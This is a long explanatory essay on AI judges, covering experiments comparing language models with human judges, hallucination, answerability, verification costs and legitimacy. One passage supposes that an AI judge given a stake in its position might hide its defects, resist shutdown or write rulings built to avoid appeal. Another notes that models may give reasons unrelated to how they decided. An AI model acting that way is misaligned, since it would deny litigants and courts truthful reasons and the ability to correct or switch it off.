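A score of 100% in the accident case measures *formalism*, deciding by the legal rule or precedent alone, without weighing sympathy or consequences the rule leaves out. Formalists think this is a judge's job, because people can plan around a rule only if courts apply it, and a judge who ignores an unwelcome rule is in effect making law. Realists reply that no legislature foresees every case, and that judges who sometimes bend a rule prevent results almost everyone would find absurd.

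The results on the damages cap give the realists some support. Judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the designated answers applied it in 46%. Of the three Wyoming judges whose answers were marked wrong, two avoided Kansas law by invoking a public policy exception. Posner and Saran suspect that some judges thought it unjust to take two-thirds of the award from a badly injured woman, though the sample is too small to establish this.

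In 2019, after the judges had taken part, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap because it violated the right to a jury trial. The judges who resisted the cap now look more like early critics of a bad law than bad lawyers. A formalist could still argue that the Kansas court was applying the state constitution, whereas a federal judge in Wyoming should not have avoided applying a Kansas statute.

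The judges' behaviour in the war-crimes case is harder to defend. Remorse may be a good reason for a shorter sentence, but the appeal was about what prosecutors had to prove, which shouldn't depend on whether the defendant mocked the court. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their reasons either, and a defendant can't challenge an influence that the judge doesn't disclose. Dislike of the cap, by contrast, would benefit any injured plaintiff, whether or not they were likeable.

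Posner and Saran lean toward thinking that GPT-4o was the worse judge in the war-crimes case, because it decided like a student. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked in an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

The argument is weaker than it looks, because students could be better than judges at applying a precedent to agreed facts, even though they would make poor judges for many other reasons, such as never having run a trial. Long experience may give judges wisdom, but it may also give them habits that a fair court would want to correct. Posner and Saran acknowledge that no objective standard shows whether GPT-4o or the judges decided better. Whether mercy and discretion are worth having even if they reduce accuracy somewhat is a separate question.

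One proposal would have AI decide low-stakes disputes in which the rules apply mechanically, with human judges able to review the results. GPT-5's later performance under the Wyoming rule fits that proposal well. It was just as consistent under the South Dakota standard, but consistency is less clearly a virtue when the law requires judgment.

### Earlier evidence from bail

Researchers can check bail decisions against whether released defendants return to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues did this in a 2018 study of bail hearings in New York, where the law required judges to consider only the risk of flight. According to Posner and Saran's summary, a statistical model with the same information as the judges predicted that risk significantly better than they did. Using the model in place of judges could have reduced jailing by 41.9% without any increase in crime.

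The study predates today's language models and tested a much simpler bail model. The model made a prediction from a defendant's criminal history and other facts, and it didn't have to read arguments or give reasons.

Even this comparison is missing data, because a court only learns whether a defendant would return for trial when the judge releases him. The jailed defendants also aren't a random sample, because judges try to jail the riskiest people and may notice things that no database records, such as courtroom behavior. If a model would have released someone the judge jailed, the judge may have made a mistake or may have seen something that wasn't in the model's data.

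Differences between judges can partly show what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose a lenient judge jails 10 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge, who sees similar people, jails 30. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 released defendants and use the model to select 20 more to jail. If fewer of the remaining 70 fled than of the 70 whom the strict judge released, the model's selections were better than the strict judge's. But this comparison can't show what would have happened to the 10 people whom even the lenient judge jailed.

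Posner and Saran point out that few important disputes depend on a single measurable quantity. No later event will reveal whether Kansas or Nebraska had the more significant relationship to the accident case. Many New York judges also considered the seriousness of the charge and public safety, which the statute excluded, so part of the model's advantage came from being limited to the goal set by law. How judges respond to such a risk score is a separate problem.

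### Facts, arguments and unsettled law

In both of Posner and Saran's experiments, the judges and the models received settled facts and written arguments from both sides. In many trials, the hardest part is establishing the facts. The builder's lawsuit over the leaking roof, for example, is largely a dispute about what happened, and the judge may have to decide which of two contradictory witnesses to believe. Neither experiment included a live witness, so the results don't show how well AI or judges assess credibility.

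They also don't show whether AI would notice that something is missing. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) asked Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, to check whether a federal agency had answered certain kinds of objection to its withdrawal of environmental regulations. The agency had received 88,800 public comments. The model produced a useful memo in 18 minutes, but it had retrieved only the top ten results for each search. A judge who read only the memo could not have known which objections it had missed.

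An AI judge's ruling can also depend on how persuasive the advocates are. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 appeals that had divided the real judges in the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. Four models acted as advocates, writing arguments for each side, and 20 model set-ups acted as judge. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so a judge unaffected by advocacy would have ruled for each advocate about half the time. The large commercial models ruled for the most persuasive advocate over the least persuasive one in roughly 66% to 79% of cases.

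Some of the gap between advocates is desirable, since a good lawyer may raise a point the judge would have missed. But the gap shrank only slightly when Suttle and Lillis gave them all a summary of the arguments from the real case, so the stronger advocates apparently won partly through presentation.

The order of the arguments has no legal relevance, but it affected the models' decisions. Swapping the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 18% of cases for the large commercial models, and in 58% for the worst small model. Random variation doesn't explain much of this, because the same large models were 89% to 97% consistent when they decided the cases without any arguments. The experiment didn't run the same test on human judges, who may also favour skilled advocates or whoever speaks last.

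A losing party might also be able to argue a model into changing its ruling. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its initial view in 11% to 18% of cases when it received the facts again with an argument for the other side. When it could also see its own earlier ruling, it switched in 55% to 66%. GPT-5.1 didn't show this tendency, so a court would need to test the particular model it planned to use. Ho and Martin found a related problem when they asked a recent model a question that included a fabricated account of what an earlier case had decided. The model accepted the account and reasoned from it.

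The evidence on AI's accuracy is mixed where the law is unsettled. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports an experiment in which models decided, for 138 insurance scenarios, whether a policy's ordinary wording covered an event. Their answers changed with the phrasing of the question and were wrong about a fifth of the time. But Ho and Martin cite another recent experiment in which models did about as well as judges at predicting how most people would interpret a disputed phrase.

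Writing a judgment is also harder than choosing between two states. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports how models did on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Their factual correctness averaged 72%, but the accuracy of their legal reasoning was below 40%. Examiners said one model's work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Newer models may well do better, but text like that is especially risky when the judge checking it is busy.

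### Invented citations and missed law

Hallucination is the best-known weakness of AI in legal work. In 2024, Dahl and colleagues found that language models hallucinated in 58% to 88% of their answers to legal questions. Specialised research products retrieve documents before answering. In a study that Ho co-wrote, they hallucinated less often, but the leading ones still did so 17% to 33% of the time. Current versions may have improved.

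Even a 17% hallucination rate is a serious problem for a court. If the errors are independent, a judge who asks ten questions has only about a 16% chance of getting ten answers without a hallucination. At a 33% rate, the chance is about 2%.

A growing database lists more than 1,800 legal decisions worldwide that discuss alleged or proven AI hallucinations. This shows the problem is common, but an error rate can't be calculated from it because nobody knows how many lawyers used AI without it inventing anything.

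General-purpose models have improved quickly. Ho and Martin report that the top model scores nearly 89% on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. They also describe a blind comparison in which contract law professors preferred AI answers to fellow professors' answers about 75% of the time. The professors rated 3.5% of the AI answers harmful, compared with nearly 40% of one colleague's answers.

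A general-purpose AI model can be more accurate than a product designed for lawyers. In August 2026, Ho and Martin asked an AI tool from Westlaw, a major legal research service, to compare state laws on open government meetings. For Pennsylvania it analysed a statute on municipal pensions instead, and for Tennessee it gave no answer. Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model, also made mistakes, but it was substantially more complete and accurate for at least seven of the ten states. In an earlier test, the Westlaw tool listed 121 federal statutory provisions that don't exist.

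People miss things too. In a 43-page appendix to a 2010 dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer of the US Supreme Court listed federal offices whose heads the president can remove only for cause. A research system from Stanford University found 93% of those offices in under an hour, along with at least eight more that plausibly belonged on the list. About a decade after the dissent, the Supreme Court ruled on one of the provisions Breyer had missed.

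Some of these errors don't require a judge's attention. A clerk or a database search can establish whether a cited case exists. But only someone who knows the law can notice that a real case doesn't support the argument, or that the most important case is missing.

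## Who answers for a wrong decision

Better models will make fewer of these mistakes, but any system that decides thousands of cases will sometimes rule against someone who should have won. That person will want to know why it happened and who will correct it. For this reason, even people who expect AI to become as accurate as a judge may want a judge to decide.

What they want is *answerability*, the duty and ability to explain a decision to those it affects and to bear the consequences if it was wrong. The argument from answerability has four steps:

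1. A grave decision needs someone who is answerable for it.
2. An AI system can't be answerable.
3. The company that built the system and the court that installed it aren't answerable in the way a judge is.
4. So a person must decide the case.

Each step is open to dispute.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the premise that it is fair to hold people responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can choose between actions. An operator who follows the manual can predict what an ordinary machine will do and is responsible for the results. The manufacturer is responsible if the machine doesn't work as described.

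A machine that keeps learning after its sale disrupts this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting at great expense. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias calls this a *responsibility gap*, in which an automated system has caused harm but it would be unfair to hold any person responsible.

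A court could avoid this problem by installing a fixed version of a model and testing it first. But *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) identifies other sources of the gap besides learning. A system may be too opaque for its users to explain, or too many people may have contributed to the result. Suppose one company trains a model, another adapts it for legal work, a ministry buys it and a clerk uploads an incomplete file. Each may have a reasonable excuse for the bad ruling that follows. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it existed in bureaucracies long before AI.

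Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and they no more control its later choices than parents control their grown children. The officer who launched it didn't choose the target. Sparrow thinks punishing the machine itself would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that would move us to sympathy. He concludes that such weapons are unfair either to the people they kill, because nobody answers for their deaths, or to the officer, who is blamed for a decision outside the officer's control.

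### Whether someone must always be answerable

Sparrow's moral reason for insisting on a responsible person is respect. Killing an enemy without anyone taking responsibility treats him like vermin, and his relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. A prison sentence is also a harm the state inflicts on purpose, so a similar entitlement seems reasonable there. It seems less pressing in the builder's lawsuit over the leaking roof, where the worst outcome is that the wrong person ends up with $40,000.

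However, we don't need to hold someone responsible for every harm. If a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars with a 20-minute signal delay loses it in a sandstorm, Matthias thinks nobody is responsible and society absorbs the cost through taxes and insurance.

Human courts cause harms of this kind too. Suppose an eyewitness honestly picks out the wrong man, and a judge sitting without a jury convicts him on evidence that would have persuaded anyone. He spends eight years in prison, though no one has behaved badly. The court is still answerable without anyone to blame, because the man can read the judge's reasons, ask a higher court to overturn the conviction and, in many places, claim compensation from the state.

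Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish culpability, which is about blame, from public accountability, the duty of public officials to explain what they do. An AI court could leave a gap in one but not the other. They criticise Matthias and Sparrow as "fatalists" who considered only blame and so thought the problem could not be solved.

Juries are harder to fit into the argument. In England and the United States, twelve people can convict someone of murder without giving reasons, and nobody can sue them for getting it wrong. A defender of the argument could reply that a judge supervises the trial and an appeal court can examine it, but would then be accepting that the institution around a decision can answer for it instead of the people who made it.

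### Whether an AI system could answer for a ruling

A patient can sue a doctor for carelessness, but judicial immunity usually stops the losing party in a case from suing the judge, even over a terrible ruling. In 1971 an Indiana judge approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing and appointed no one to represent the girl, who believed the operation was to remove her appendix. She later learned the truth and sued, but in *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978) the US Supreme Court held that the judge was immune.

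Judicial immunity is meant to let judges rule without worrying about which side is more likely to sue them. It doesn't cover non-judicial acts or cases where the judge has no jurisdiction at all, and judges can still be prosecuted for bribery.

Judges rarely lose their jobs over a mistake. Congress can remove a federal judge by impeachment, but it has done so only a handful of times since 1789, and for misconduct rather than honest errors of law. Many US states elect judges, so voters there can vote a judge out over an unpopular ruling, even if it was correct.

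A judge therefore answers for a decision mostly by giving reasons and facing an appeal. An AI system could be subject to both, since a higher court can reverse a ruling regardless of who or what made it. Caputo (2025) points out in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that courts also have long practice in reviewing decisions they don't fully understand. A US court reviewing an expert agency's decision can check whether the agency gave reasons and considered the whole record, even if the court can't tell whether the decision was right.

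Caputo adds that algorithms are often easier to explain and correct than people. For example, GPT-4.1's mistakes in the accident experiment apparently all came from one tendency. A developer who found it might be able to fix it for every court at once, whereas a judicial college would have to persuade judges one by one.

Agencies must give their true reasons and not invent plausible ones afterwards, but a language model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Judges' explanations can also omit what influenced them. None of the judges in the war-crimes experiment mentioned the sympathy that seems to have affected their decisions. Still, a higher court can at least assume that a judge knows what it means to give a false reason and has something to lose by doing so.

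DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that this last difference is the important one. People with authority know that they may lose their standing or their career if they misuse it. Engineers can retrain an AI system or switch it off, but it has no career to protect, so the prospect of consequences doesn't restrain it when it acts. Career consequences restrain a judge with life tenure less than they restrain most professionals, though judges do care about reversals, promotion and their reputation among colleagues.

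Developers might try to give an AI system a stake of its own. DeBardeleben doubts that this would be safer, because a system that wanted to keep its position might hide its defects or resist being shut down. A system that got fewer cases each time a higher court reversed it might learn to write rulings that are hard to appeal.

### Whether the developer or the court could answer instead

Compensating the builder for a faulty AI ruling that costs him $40,000 doesn't require a human judge. The AI system can't pay damages, but the state could repay him from taxes, the vendor could guarantee its product, or the court could buy insurance. Money is a much poorer remedy for eight years in prison, whether an AI system or a human judge made the mistake.

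Blame is sometimes easy to place. A vendor that hid bad test results is at fault, and so is a court that used a system for custody disputes after the vendor had warned against that use. The gap in responsibility arises when a ruling goes wrong even though everyone took reasonable care.

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that responsibility for what a weapon does can be shared across the military chain of command. Courts also have a hierarchy. A legislature would authorise the AI system, officials would choose and test it, and a chief judge would decide which cases it handled. Each could answer for their own part, but none of them would have considered the builder's evidence.

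DeBardeleben agrees that organisations should be liable, but argues that liability has to affect how they set up a system before it acts, because otherwise it mostly matters after the harm is done. For a court, this might mean restricting the types of case the system handles, recording what it read, and delaying enforcement long enough for someone to object.

The table is a rough comparison of what a wronged party could get.

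| What the party may want | If a judge decided | If AI decided |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The judge's, perhaps incomplete | The system's, perhaps not the real ones |
| Correction | A higher court | A higher court |
| Compensation | The state, where the law allows it | The state, the vendor or an insurer |
| A decision-maker with something to lose | The judge's reputation and, rarely, job | Only officials and companies further from the case |

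The two columns differ too little to support the argument, at least for disputes about money. The clearest difference is in the last row, and it matters most where a careless decision could do harm that no later payment would repair.

### Whether a person has to decide each case

The person who answers for decisions might not have to make each one. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that someone of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous machine does. A chief justice could do this for an AI system that decides small claims, and promise to resign if it failed badly. Losing parties would then have someone to hold responsible, but the chief justice couldn't explain why any one of them lost without reading the file.

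Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions for human control. *Tracking* means that the system responds to the facts and to the moral reasons that matter to the people who design and use it. If the law treats sole care of a young child as a reason for a shorter sentence, a sentencing system must take that into account. *Tracing* means that every result leads back to at least one person who helped design or operate the system and who understands it and what is at stake.

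Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. A carefully designed system might meet both without supervision, and supervision doesn't guarantee that a system will. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that a person "in the loop" isn't in control if they lack the information to judge the result or simply press a button when a light comes on.

Sparrow saw a related problem in fighter aircraft. A pilot may make the final decision to fire but rely on software to label the other aircraft as friend or foe. A judge who reads an AI summary instead of the file is in much the same position, because the system has selected which facts the judge will see.

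When an automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this. Blaming the human protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash.

Suppose a judge has to approve 60 AI drafts in an eight-hour day, or one every eight minutes. A judge under that pressure is likely to miss errors. If one of the drafts sends the wrong person to prison, the court can say that a human decided, the vendor can say that its product only advised, and the newspapers will name the judge. Judicial immunity makes this worse for the prisoner, who can blame the judge but can't sue for damages. The argument from answerability therefore supports a human decision only if the human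 has the time, information and authority to depart from the AI's draft.

Matthias thought that in some settings it was pointless to insist on such a person. One of his examples is software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no specialist. He argues that if a specialist were available to check every result, nobody would need the machine. That is too strong, since a tool that halves a specialist's time per patient is useful even if the specialist checks everything. But his argument does apply where nobody is available to check, and a country with a ten-year queue for land disputes may be close to that.

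### When review is worth its cost

An economist would ask whether checking the system's work prevents enough harm to justify the expense. Review pays if:

cost of review < fall in the probability of error × loss from an error

Suppose a judge's review costs $200 and a wrong ruling causes a loss of $50,000. If review cuts the error rate from 2% to 1%, it saves an average of $500 per case, which is $300 more than it costs. If a better model is wrong in only 0.2% of cases and review cuts this to 0.1%, it saves an average of $50, which is $150 less than it costs. When the judge catches half the errors, as in both examples, review costs more than it saves once the model's error rate falls below 0.8%.

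That point comes later when the stakes are higher. If review cuts the error rate from 0.2% to 0.1%, it is worth its cost when a wrong decision would cause a loss of more than $200,000. That seems a low value to put on years of wrongful imprisonment, but it is five times the builder's whole claim.

The case for having human reviewers catch mistakes therefore weakens as AI improves, but someone must still answer for the decisions. With an error rate of 0.02%, a court that decides 40,000 cases a year would still get eight wrong, and it would owe an explanation to those eight people and to everyone who rightly lost. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that an AI system may be able to establish that its own work is correct, but that high-stakes uses still need someone who understands the work and accepts responsibility for it. People can remain responsible without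 reviewing everything. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026), which takes a similar view of responsibility in science, would concentrate scarce human checking on uncertain, consequential and neglected research.

In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) model an organisation that gives a task to whichever worker, human or AI, is cheaper after allowing for the risk of errors, legal trouble and damage to its reputation. If AI's costs never rise and human costs stay the same, then once it is cheapest to give AI the whole task, it remains so. A person keeps part of that task only if the costs are tied or a rule outside the comparison, such as a minimum human share, requires it. Somebody would have to impose human answerability as a rule of this kind.

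The result also depends on whose loss counts. A wrong ruling may cost the losing party $50,000 and the court nothing, so a court that considered only its own budget would skip the $200 review even when the review would save the public $500.

### Verification and liability as the scarce inputs

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy around this problem. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. They expect the cost of producing answers to fall toward the cost of computing power. People who can verify the answers, and people or firms willing to accept liability for them, would then remain scarce. They list judicial sentencing, medical diagnosis and structural engineering as work limited by "not the production of the answer, but the assumption of liability".

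They write the cost of verifying a task as:

c = w × t ÷ S

Here w is the expert's wage, t is how long it takes to learn whether the result was right, and S is the expert's experience. More experience makes checking faster but can make it more expensive. If an expert with twice the experience earns three times the wage, checking costs 50% more.

In their model, a task is safe to automate if AI does it for less than a human wage and the cost of checking is within the organisation's budget for it. Where AI is cheap and checking is too expensive, they expect many organisations to use AI unchecked. The checking budget rises with the share of the harm the organisation has to pay for. It falls as AI becomes better aligned, meaning it more reliably does what people intend, just as the $200 review loses its value when errors become rare.

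Sentencing fits this theory poorly. A programmer may learn of an error in milliseconds, but a wrongful conviction can take decades to come to light, if it ever does, so t is very large. Judicial immunity also keeps the judge's financial liability close to zero. Under the theory, sentencing therefore looks like work that courts would hand to AI without checking it. Catalini and colleagues define liability broadly enough to include legal enforcement and damage to reputation, which could cover reversal on appeal. But in that case, rules that legislatures could change keep a human in sentencing, and the market for risk has little to do with it. They also acknowledge that their discussion of liability is only a sketch and leave the full formal treatment for a later version.

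They also don't expect human supervision to last by itself. Automation removes the junior work through which people learn to check, and experts' corrections, such as a judge's edits to drafts, become training data for the systems that may replace them. Catalini told MIT Sloan that calls to restrict AI to helping human workers are unlikely to withstand competitive pressure. Courts face less of that pressure than companies do, although businesses can take many of their disputes to private arbitrators.

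One objection is that organisations may automate the checking too. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) describes a possible future in which AI systems check one another and people look only at uncertain or high-consequence decisions. Catalini and colleagues reply that similar systems share blind spots, so their agreement creates false confidence. The risk depends on how often the systems make the same errors. Suppose one system is wrong in 2% of cases and a second catches 90% of its errors. Errors then remain in 0.2% of cases. If the second system misses half of the errors because of shared blind spots and catches 90% of the rest, errors remain in 1.1% of cases. Catalini and colleagues assume that the overlap is large but don't measure it. A court could measure it on old cases before deciding how much to rely on the second system.

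Another objection is that verification may not be people's main contribution. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that even if a computer could check every result perfectly, people would still have to specify what they want from new kinds of work. Many lawsuits need no new specification, because the statute already provides one. But when a judge must decide which state has the "most significant relationship" to an accident, a draft may have no settled answer to be checked against. The judge is partly deciding what the standard means, and an insurer's promise to pay for mistakes doesn't help the judge decide it.

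## Why people may want a human judge even if AI is accurate

Suppose an AI system decided cases as accurately as a good judge, and the state paid for its occasional mistakes. Stephen Gageler, the chief justice of Australia, thinks the technology may be close. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*, he said a language model trained on the law reports could probably write something that looks like a well-reasoned judgment of his court. He also expected that such a model could already predict outcomes about as well as an individual judge, or would within two years.

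Someone who loses a case before an accurate AI judge could still ask why they should accept its ruling. A decision has *legitimacy* when people have reason to accept it as binding even if they lose. Legitimacy depends partly on accuracy, but it may also depend on who decided and how. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) point out in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people obey the law partly because they consider it fair. A homeowner who loses to a builder and thinks the hearing was a sham is less likely to pay voluntarily.

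### Being heard and given reasons

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that courts differ from other ways of settling disputes in how people take part. Voters cast ballots and businesses bargain, while the parties to a lawsuit present evidence and arguments for a decision in their favour. Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, adds that a hearing respects people by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. An AI system might correctly conclude from photographs alone that the builder's roof leaked, but neither side would have taken part in Fuller's sense.

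Courts already care about more than the result. In 2008 the High Court of Australia ordered a new trial because the trial judge had repeatedly fallen asleep. Chief Justice Robert French wrote that if a court does not appear to attend to the evidence, it does not appear to be following the judicial process.

*What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision Against You?* (Lee, 2026) describes a Supreme Court of Canada case about a judge who copied large parts of one side's written submissions into the judgment. The court held that copying does not automatically invalidate a judgment. The losing side must show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge never considered the issues independently. A judgment's validity could therefore depend on whether the judge thought the case through, even if the wording were the same.

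The best objection to preferring human judges for the reasons they give is that they often give very few. Volokh (2019) notes in *Chief Justice Robots* that busy judges often decide a request in one line, whereas an AI judge could write full reasons every time. He accepts that those reasons might not describe how the system reached its answer, but he only wants them to justify the result. He also doubts that judges can reliably say why they believed one witness over another.

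A litigant might get more from an AI system that answers each of her arguments than from a judge who skims the file and writes "motion denied", but she may not feel heard. In a feature on robot judges, The Nation (2026) argued that they can't reproduce the feeling that someone has listened to your argument, because they compute and don't deliberate. Earlier experiments had tested part of that claim, and the results were less favourable to human judges than one might expect.

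### A judge who could stand in the defendant's place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that whoever judges should be someone who could be judged in turn. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft lives under the same law and could one day face the same charge. This encourages humility and makes a verdict something citizens do to one another rather than something an outside power does to them. By this standard, even an accurate AI should not replace a human judge, because an AI cannot currently be a defendant.

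In a later article, they say their argument would apply even if machines produced better results by every measure.

In practice, judges seldom face much risk of ending up in the defendant's position. A judge with a secure salary is unlikely to be evicted or to steal food. A defender of the role-reversal argument could reply that it is enough for the judge to be subject to the same laws. But if a remote possibility is enough, role reversal may do little to make judges humble.

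In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) objects that role reversal is a formal ideal that serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. We may need role reversal when people judge one another but not when machines judge people.

The strength of this objection depends on why people want a human judge. Some want to stop officials from being harsher on others than they would be on themselves. An AI system might meet that aim, since it has no comfortable life that sets it apart from defendants, and its developers can test it for harshness. Others want citizens to govern one another, which an AI system can't make happen by taking a citizen's place, however well it does on tests. People who value this kind of self-government have a reason to keep human judges that better technology can't remove, though others may not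 think it justifies a worse or slower court.

### Mercy, discretion and changes in the law

In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. Volokh replies that we need "wise or compassionate judgments rather than wise or compassionate judges". If a panel that didn't know who wrote each ruling found the AI system's rulings more compassionate, he would count that as success.

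People disagree about whether mercy is a kind of result or a kind of act. Suppose a statute takes six months off the sentence of every first offender with a sick child. We wouldn't normally call that reduction mercy, because the law owed it to the offender. On the second view, mercy is leniency from someone who was free to refuse it, so a machine can be lenient but not merciful because it isn't free to refuse. This distinction may matter less to the prisoner than to philosophers, since he goes home six months early either way.

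There is some evidence that people notice it, though. In a laboratory game played for small sums of real money, either a computer or another participant fined players who held back money from a common fund. In one version there were two possible fines, and the computer picked between them at random. Players rated the milder fine as fairer when a person had chosen it. They might have rated the computer higher if its choice had depended on their behaviour.

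Judges also use discretion when the law gives no clear answer. Eric Posner, whose experiments found AI more formalist than judges, said in his April lecture that in a close case "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it", according to the University of Chicago Law School. He also thinks that language models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, but not the motives and institutional pressures that the opinions leave out. The war-crimes experiment suggests that some of those unwritten influences are not worth preserving.

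The law professors Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman, whose 2019 work Volokh discusses, call it an open question whether anyone can program a system to depart from a rule when applying it strictly would be unjust. They also worry that the law would change to suit AI. For example, some definitions of murder depend on whether the killer had a "malignant heart". If AI handled measurable facts well and moral judgments badly, a legislature might replace that test with something easier to measure. The AI would then look more accurate because the law no longer required that moral judgment.

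The Victorian Law Reform Commission has a related concern about the common law, which judges develop through their decisions. A language model reproduces patterns in past cases, so it might never take the law in a new direction. In 1932, for instance, Britain's highest court let a woman sue a drinks manufacturer over an alleged snail in her ginger beer, although she had no contract with the company. A model trained on the earlier cases would probably have predicted that she would lose.

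But two of the five judges thought so too, and most trial judges never change the law this way. A court could let AI apply settled rules and send new questions to human appeal judges, but it is hard to recognise which cases raise new questions. Advocate's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* argues that conscience rarely matters in most cases but is "the whole game" in some, and that a case that looks routine can turn out to need it. If the AI system does the sorting, the cases that most need a human judge may never reach one.

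### Influence over every court at once

Judicial independence means that judges decide cases free from pressure by governments, companies and the parties. The Victorian Law Reform Commission warns that companies that supply AI to courts could gain undue influence, and that developers' technical choices could build in biases. It also reports that Justice Perry of Australia's Federal Court is concerned that foreign states could use privately developed tools for interference or surveillance.

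The danger comes largely from the number of cases that depend on one system. In the court with 100 judges who each close 400 cases a year, a landlords' lobby that corrupted one judge could affect at most 400 cases a year. If every ruling came from the same model, one update could affect all 40,000. An update that changed 2% of the outcomes would reverse 800 rulings a year, and each might look reasonable to the tenant who lost. A vendor could also cause this by accident, if retraining its model to be more cautious about medical questions changed how it treats evictions.

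Volokh replies that human judges are not free from influence. Some want to please voters, campaign donors or a president who could promote them. Developers can also test an AI judge by giving it the same case twice, changing only the defendant's race and clearing its memory in between, which nobody can do with a human judge.

A court could use similar tests before accepting an update. If it ran 1,000 past cases through the old and new versions, a 2% shift would change about 20 results. But results can also differ between identical runs, as GPT-4o's did in the war-crimes case, so the court would have to run each case many times to tell a small bias from noise. It would also need the right to refuse the update, which a court that rents its AI system may not have.

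Keeping human judges doesn't fully protect judicial independence. If all 100 judges read summaries from the same model, an update that makes it play down tenants' evidence could influence all of them while each believed the decision was their own. Independence is therefore as much a reason to control who supplies a court's AI assistant as to keep AI from deciding cases.

### The case for accepting AI judges

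Volokh thinks we should in principle accept an AI system as a judge if its opinions persuade experts at least as often as an average judge's do. To test this, the system and ten average judges would write opinions in ten cases, and a panel of ten experts would evaluate the opinions without knowing who wrote which. He doesn't think the system has to match the best judges, because most litigants don't get them. He would want a separate test for finding facts, using cases where the testers know what really happened.

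Volokh compares the change to a law firm promoting a junior lawyer. The partners review each of her drafts until they trust her judgment, then make her a partner and stop. If judges find that they almost never have to correct an AI system's drafts, Volokh sees little reason to keep checking each one. He accepts that AI judges would generally need constitutional authorisation in the United States.

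Persuasiveness is a risky way to choose between opinions, because a gifted writer can persuade readers of either side. Volokh's imagined AI judge would write the best opinion it could for each outcome and choose the more persuasive one. The panel would presumably have to read both too, or it might approve one it would have rejected after seeing the other. Skilled advocacy swayed the models that Suttle and Lillis tested, so a system that chose the most persuasive opinion could reward style.

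The test also deliberately measures only what the judge writes, because Volokh thinks the judge's oath and sense of responsibility are valuable as means to good results. A blind test won't persuade someone who thinks that citizens should judge one another, however well the AI does. Volokh concedes that the public's refusal to accept AI judges may be reason enough not to have them, even if the refusal is irrational. But he expects attitudes to soften, as they did toward life insurance and in vitro fertilisation.

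The law professor Aziz Huq denies that there is an absolute or inherent right to a human decision, according to Hietsch's *The Ethical Case for Algorithmic Adjudication*. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia quote his view that judges' discretion has had "dismaying and socially destructive effects". This is a serious challenge to the argument from mercy, because a judge who is free to spare one defendant is also free to be harsh to another, and she may spare those who remind her of her own children. A defender of mercy has to show that courts can limit this favouritism without removing the discretion that makes mercy possible.

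The most urgent argument for AI judges is that some people can't get a judge at all. Volokh suspects that much of the public's hostility to courts comes from their cost and delay, and that a cheap, fast AI court would overcome most people's unease about AI judges. If a builder is owed $4,000 and suing would cost him $5,000, telling him that he deserves a human hearing doesn't help him much. Delay also weakens the hearing, because witnesses forget what they saw.

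A government could instead hire more judges. Lee, a Canadian lawyer, blames the overload in Canada's courts on governments that haven't paid for enough judges, clerks and courtrooms. Lee may be right, but if a government still doesn't pay for them, a litigant's choice is between an AI ruling and no ruling. None of the four arguments for human judges gives that litigant much reason to prefer no ruling.

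### What people say about fairness

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested whether Americans consider AI judges less fair than human judges. In September 2020, 1,710 adults each read one of three stories in which a judge rules against John Smith, a 25-year-old. He fails to get a refund for a $2,500 camera, has to stay in jail before his trial on a drugs charge, or gets the maximum 15 years for manslaughter.

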